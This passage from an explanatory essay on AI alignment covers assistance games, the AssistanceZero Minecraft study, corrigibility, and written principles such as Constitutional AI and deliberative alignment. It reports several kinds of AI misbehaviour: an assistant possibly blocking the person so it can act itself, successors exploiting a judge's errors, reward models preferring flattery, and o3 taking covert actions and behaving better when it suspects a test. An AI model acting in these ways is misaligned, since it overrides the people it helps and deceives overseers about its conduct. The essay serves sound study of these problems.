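This reply correctly identifies where the failure happens, but accepting it means giving up much of the approach's appeal, which was the hope that an uncertain system would let developers correct it even if they had misdescribed human values. That safety now depends on a rule that would find the right values given enough evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply such a rule. Defenders can still hope that the limit is far away, or that the science of human choice will improve as fast as AI does.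 In the meantime, a system that asks before it cancels Ruth's Friday meetings will avoid many ordinary mistakes, though its developers would still be wise to give it an off switch that works even when the system is confident in a mistaken view of human values.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees a blueprint of a house, and an assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point for each block incorrectly placed or removed.

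An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Early in training, almost every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

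The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero's search through possible moves, which requires predicting the reward for each move and the other player's next action. Both depend on the hidden blueprint here, so one part of AssistanceZero's network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the person's next action. The search uses both predictions.

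Training also requires a simulated person. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways of modelling them. After ten minutes, real builders working alone had finished 80% of a house. Models built on the assumption that people act almost perfectly had finished at least 99%, and they predicted real people's actions poorly. A model trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions much better but had finished only 41%, because its small mistakes added up. A model that combined imitation with some planning had finished 75%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant.

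The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted the builder's next action and took that action when confident, like a program that completes a line of code. The other was further trained to copy an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
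|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house with different assistants in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

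This is good evidence that a system can learn to help with a goal it can't see, and that this approach can work better than imitation. The comparison put imitation at some disadvantage, since only half of the 18 recorded sessions included the expert assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people can't easily judge a single action, such as one step to the left. A blueprint is a much simpler goal than Ruth's values. The researchers could check every block against it during training, and the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable.

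They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would still get a low score if it only fooled the user, and it would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. But the judge's score is another proxy for human values, so a successor could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

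Several papers develop parts of this idea. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models that decide when to ask for clarification. It uses ordinary language to describe what the user might want. To make its tests more realistic, it gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the assistant meets. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. It gives efficient methods for both to learn to achieve nearly a fixed fraction of the best joint strategy's performance.

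*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what an assistant can learn by watching someone act as if she were alone. Suppose Ruth either wants only eleven o'clock or is equally happy with eleven and three, and the assistant thinks both are equally likely. She picks eleven. She would always do that in the first case and would do it half the time in the second, so the assistant can be only two-thirds sure that eleven is all she wants. Choosing more carefully wouldn't raise that figure, because no other time would suit her better in either case. In the paper's alternative, the person chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant interprets them that way. Ruth might refuse three o'clock in advance, for example. This works only if she knows that the assistant is learning from her and takes the trouble to teach it.

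### Written principles as a check

People can also teach a system by telling it what they want. Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Soares's objection to written goals applies to any such document that a system treats as its only goal. But when developers also use behavioural data, the principles don't have to describe everything people value. They can still be useful for catching errors in what a system learns from behaviour.

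In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, then trained on the revised answers. A model also used the principles to judge answers, but only for harmlessness. People judged helpfulness, and Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets of judgements. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, introduced in 2024, a model learns the text of the rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers.

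A rule can reverse what a system would learn from users' choices. When 70% of users preferred praise for a business plan to a frank warning, the reward model scored the praise 0.85 higher. If a judge applying a rule against flattery scores the warning 1.2 higher, and the developer adds the two scores, the warning's total is 0.35 higher. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give the rule. Disagreement between the two scores also shows the developer which answers to examine.

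A rule is not enough if nobody checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update without testing for it.

Principles have the same weakness as Alice's reward, because people write them with particular situations in mind. Knowing the reasons for a principle can help a system apply it to a case the writers didn't foresee, just as the reasons behind American land law helped people decide what to do about aeroplanes. Anthropic therefore devotes much of the constitution it published in January 2026 to explaining why it wants certain behaviour.

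*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI models followed written rules against deception and covert action in unfamiliar situations after being taught those rules. On tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often noted in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they did, so the rules may have less effect in ordinary use.

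Principles can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on requests that set one legitimate principle against another. It found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' responses differed substantially, and these cases often exposed contradictions or gaps in the written rules. Ruth's successor would face such a conflict if its principles were to respect her choices and to protect her time with her children, and she accepted a call at seven in the evening.
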